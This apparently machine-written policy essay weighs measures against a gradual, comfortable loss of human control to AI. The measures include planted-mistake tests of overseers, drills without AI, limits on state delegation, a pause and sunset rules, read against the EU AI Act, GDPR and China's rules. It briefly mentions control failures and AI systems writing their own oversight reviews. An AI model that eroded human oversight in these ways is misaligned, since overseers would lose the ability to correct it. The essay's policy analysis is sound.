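Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects that many such measures fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If every programmer has AI write her code, for example, she may be getting more of what she wants. Complexity is also a doubtful sign, because tax law was hard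 to understand long before AI, and an AI system could write clear laws that nobody had asked for.

The post suggests testing human overseers with planted mistakes, as in the housing-office trial proposed earlier. One reader replied that such tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect. An overseer may spot a mistake but keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a department that takes months to respond. Investigators should also check whether anything changes after she objects.

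David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. The index would track how much agency people are losing. He admitted that research on remedies was still at the "beta" stage. An index could attract attention that separate statistics would not, but a single number can hide a serious loss. A country that scores 70 out of 100 for its economy, courts, parliament and power grid has the same average as one that scores 90 for the first three and 10 for the grid, but only the second may be unable to switch its systems off. The index's publishers should therefore report each score and treat a very low one as a warning, whatever the average is.

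Monitoring public bodies easily passes the proportionality test, since it imposes little burden and no milder measure would produce the same information. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how many people form relationships with AI, how deep those relationships are, and the influence AI systems have on their users. Monitoring citizens in this way is harder to defend, because a government that collected such data about named people would gain power over them. It should settle for anonymous surveys and samples.

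In 2026 the European Union weakened one source of information about AI, a public database. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. If a system falls within a listed category but the company judges that it isn't high-risk, the company must still enter it in the database. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Omnibus reduced what companies must disclose about these systems. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, campaigned against such changes, but its complaint that outsiders will find it harder to track AI across countries seems fair.

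### Keeping the right and the skill to decide

The second measure would protect people's ability to regain control. Parliament would keep the legal power to dismiss any AI system, and certain officials would have to practise working without AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in the groups that make decisions about democratic government, military force and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

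A legal right to overrule AI is the milder measure, but it may not be enough. Duvenaud predicted to Wiblin that politicians of every party would promise to keep humans in the loop, but that governments would not keep the promise because competition would make it ineffective. Even if a government did keep it, there might be nobody left who could tell when to overrule the system. Requiring people to practise working without AI would help with that problem if skills fade without practice. Trials on doctors and programmers gave mixed results, so the evidence supports requiring drills in a few critical institutions better than it supports requiring them of every employer.

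In offices that still employ enough people, having each official work without AI for one week in every quarter would reduce output by at most about 8%, because those weeks make up about 8% of the year. If officials were half as productive in those weeks, the loss would be about 4%. The practice is much more expensive where AI would otherwise have replaced the officials altogether, because the state has to pay their salaries all year to keep their skills available.

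Some institutions already accept such burdens. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then started again in 2015 without the navy having to give up its satellite receivers. It did so partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

### Limits on AI in particular state functions

A limit on what the state may delegate takes effect earlier than practice does, because it prevents the handover. The AI Act, for example, already bars police who use live facial recognition in public places from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has harmful legal effects on a person.

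The advocate has to show that handing a particular function to AI would make it harder to take back others. That is plausible for running elections, commanding the army and changing the rules about AI, since people would need all three to remove a system that had stopped serving them. It is implausible for reading X-rays. She also has to show that a milder measure, such as requiring an official's approval, would fail. Planting mistakes in the decisions sent for approval could test this. If officials still catch most of the mistakes, their approval provides some protection and a prohibition isn't necessary.

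Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because limits often require people to give up something valuable, and the more people give up, the more they gain by evading the limits. They also warn that if only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have least influence. This worry is more serious for factories and armies than for courts, because a country can let its judges deliberate without falling far behind its rivals.

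Limiting the state's own use of AI also requires little surveillance of anyone else. Limits on AI-made culture would be riskier. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that protected people from such culture could come to decide what they may say and see, which would weaken their control over the government.

Ruth, the voter who doesn't mind who writes the laws, might also want to let software choose her job and investments. Forbidding this for her own good would be paternalism, which Mill's harm principle rules out. Limiting what ministries delegate to AI is easier to justify because their decisions also bind Tom, who wants voters to decide. But if 80% of voters wanted AI judges, a ban would let the other 20% overrule them. Banning only irrevocable delegation would reduce this conflict, since the 80% could have AI judges for as long as they remained a majority.

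### A general pause

A general pause on developing more capable AI would delay every later advance, including many that threaten nobody's agency. It is also poorly suited to preventing a comfortable loss of control, because ministries could keep handing work to existing models while officials lost the ability to draft laws. To justify a pause, an advocate needs evidence that the next generation of models would make the loss much more likely, that enough other countries would join, and that people would use the time well.

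She can argue that nothing milder than a pause would work. If competition defeats every promise to keep people involved, as Duvenaud expects, perhaps the only safe course is not to build the systems. However, a pause gives up far more value than a limit on ministries does, so by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, companies and governments would gain more by breaking it. Inspectors might find a few large data centres easier to watch than thousands of offices, but that advantage would shrink as cheaper methods let more people train powerful models.

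Matthew Barnett, who defends a peaceful handover, makes the most serious objection, which is that delaying AI would postpone medical breakthroughs that could save lives. He has suggested that if a pause set back major discoveries by a decade, around a billion people alive today could die prematurely. In *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, he complains that advocates of delay treat the harm to living people as negligible beside the danger of extinction.

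That figure looks too high. A post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author favours much slower AI development, puts deaths worldwide at about 150,000 a day. At that rate, about 550 million people die in ten years. Deaths will rise as populations age, which narrows the gap, but even 550 million would be right only if AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the day it arrived. A more cautious estimate is still alarming. If a pause delayed medical progress by six months, and AI would have prevented 5% of deaths during that time, the pause would cause about 1.4 million deaths.

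An advocate of the pause who fears extinction can reply that far more people would die without it. If she fears only a painless loss of agency, she has to say that self-government is worth the lives of patients who would die because of the pause, since nobody in that future dies for lack of human control. Some people have accepted such losses for their own country's independence, but a worldwide pause would impose them on patients who had not agreed.

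Barnett rejects the objection that withholding a future benefit is not the same as harming people, and compares a government that forcibly stops AI companies from finding cures to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The comparison is imperfect, since the surgeon has a treatment ready for a particular patient and the companies may never find a cure. Expected deaths still count against a pause, whether or not they are classed as harm.

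Barnett also worries about how a pause would be enforced. He expects it to require coercion and surveillance far more burdensome than the controls on nuclear weapons, especially once AI is used throughout the economy. An authority that decided who could run large computers might become hard to remove. He also doubts that people would use the extra time to make AI better, though he concedes that a short pause of known length, devoted to improving how people build AI and without other drawbacks, might bring some benefit.

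A comfortable loss of agency therefore doesn't justify a general pause while milder measures remain untried, though other dangers might. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, followed failures of security and control, and the case for them didn't depend on whether contented people had lost anything.

### Would a painless loss meet the thresholds in existing law?

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which protects people from manipulation, applies only if four conditions hold together:

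- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

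A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that the rule exists to protect individual autonomy as well as wellbeing. So European lawmakers already accept protecting autonomy as a legitimate aim, but they don't treat harm to autonomy as sufficient for a ban.

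The Commission lists the main relevant harms as physical, psychological, financial and economic. In one of its examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking falls outside the ban, because any discomfort is temporary and the benefit to users' health outweighs it. The served version of the test case resembles that chatbot on the scale of a country, so it would probably fall outside the ban too.

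Under the European Commission's guidelines, long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, and regulators should consider systemic and indirect effects. The advocate could cite both points, but irreversibility makes an existing harm worse and doesn't show that a loss of political influence is a harm of the relevant kind. The Commission mentions broader harms to society only as a factor that may compound other harms. It also says the bans should be read narrowly, because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedom and brings the highest fines. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could read the bans more broadly.

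Much of the test case also involves no manipulation, since ministers knowingly accept drafts that are better than their own. A system that hid options from voters might be deceptive, but someone would still have to prove significant harm. In the drifting version, proving it might become possible once the hospitals declined, but by then it would be too late. Consent also matters. The Commission says a language app may use subliminal techniques if its users understand this and freely agree.

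Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not depend on harm, so even a perfectly fair decision can breach it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

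A person's token signature may not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By similar reasoning, decisions on housing claims might still count as automated if the official responsible always follows an AI system's advice.

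A painless loss could meet this threshold when the decision concerns one person's home or loan. Article 22 doesn't cover decisions that concern everybody, such as where to build a factory, how to word a law or what to teach in schools. A country could therefore comply with Article 22 in every individual case and still become like the country in the test case.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing such products. In a December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed barring providers from aiming to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them addicted. The draft would also require providers to assess each user's dependence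 and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

Under the draft, a company would have to act on a user's dependence even if she was enjoying herself, so a painless loss of agency in private life could meet the threshold. But the rules concern services that imitate human personality and engage people emotionally, so they would not cover an AI system that quietly drafted laws. The draft also shows how protection can reduce agency. To measure dependence, a company has to watch its users' emotions, and citizens cannot vote out the government that supervises the company.

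So none of these three laws would prevent the whole test case. To fill the gap, a legislature could write a law that applies once people lose the ability to reverse a public decision, which an inspector can test without settling whether anyone is worse off. The EU could consider this regularly, since the Commission must assess every year whether to amend the list of bans, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) by the law firm WilmerHale. The Omnibus added two bans in 2026, which AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says cover intimate images made without consent and material depicting child sexual abuse. Both bans address injuries that hardly anyone disputes, so they are weak precedents for banning a painless loss of agency.

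### Rules that expire

A rule that ends unless parliament renews it can be reasonable on evidence too weak for a permanent one. Suppose a rule costs 1 over its lifetime, and brings a gain of 5 if officials really are losing control and nothing if they aren't. As a permanent law, it is worthwhile only if the chance that they are losing control is above 20%. Now suppose that parliament can try it for two years at a cost of 0.1, and will then know whether to keep it. If the chance is 10%, the permanent law is worth

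0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5

and the trial is worth

0.1 × (5 − 0.9) − 0.1 = 0.31

The trial is worthwhile if the chance is above about 2.4%, or above about 4.9% if the review would detect only half of the real losses. If parliament renews the rule whatever the review finds, the trial amounts to passing the permanent law in two stages, and the advocate should have to meet the 20% standard.

A government can fix the date on which a rule changes, or tie the change to a measurable trigger. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission wanted the duties on high-risk systems to begin only after it had confirmed that technical standards and compliance tools were available, but the Council and the European Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around and harder to manipulate than triggers, but they don't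 adjust to what people learn in the meantime. For rules that protect human agency, a combination would work better, with a fixed date on which the rule expires and a trigger that allows a stronger one.

| Measure | Evidence needed to begin | Trigger for a stronger measure | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring public bodies | A plausible way in which people could lose influence | Officials miss many more planted mistakes than they used to | Review after five years |
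| Practice without AI | Signs that skills fade in similar work | Offices can't regain their old standard within a month | Less frequent practice |
| Limit on one state function | Officials fail the tests, and practice hasn't helped | The same failure in several functions that depend on one another | The limit ends after two years |
| General pause | Milder limits have failed, and enough countries would join | None | The pause ends on its fixed date |

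These figures are only suggestions, but a legislature should set them before it sees the results, or whoever dislikes the outcome will argue for different ones. Officials may also train for the test and neglect the skill it measures, so inspectors should vary the mistakes they plant.

Biologists ended a pause in this way in 1975. The year before, leading researchers had called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and regulators relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. The scientists who reviewed the danger understood the experiments and could have continued the halt. A review of AI in government needs people with the same independence. An expiry date offers no protection if the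 systems under review write the report and ministers sign it because it is better than anything they could write themselves.
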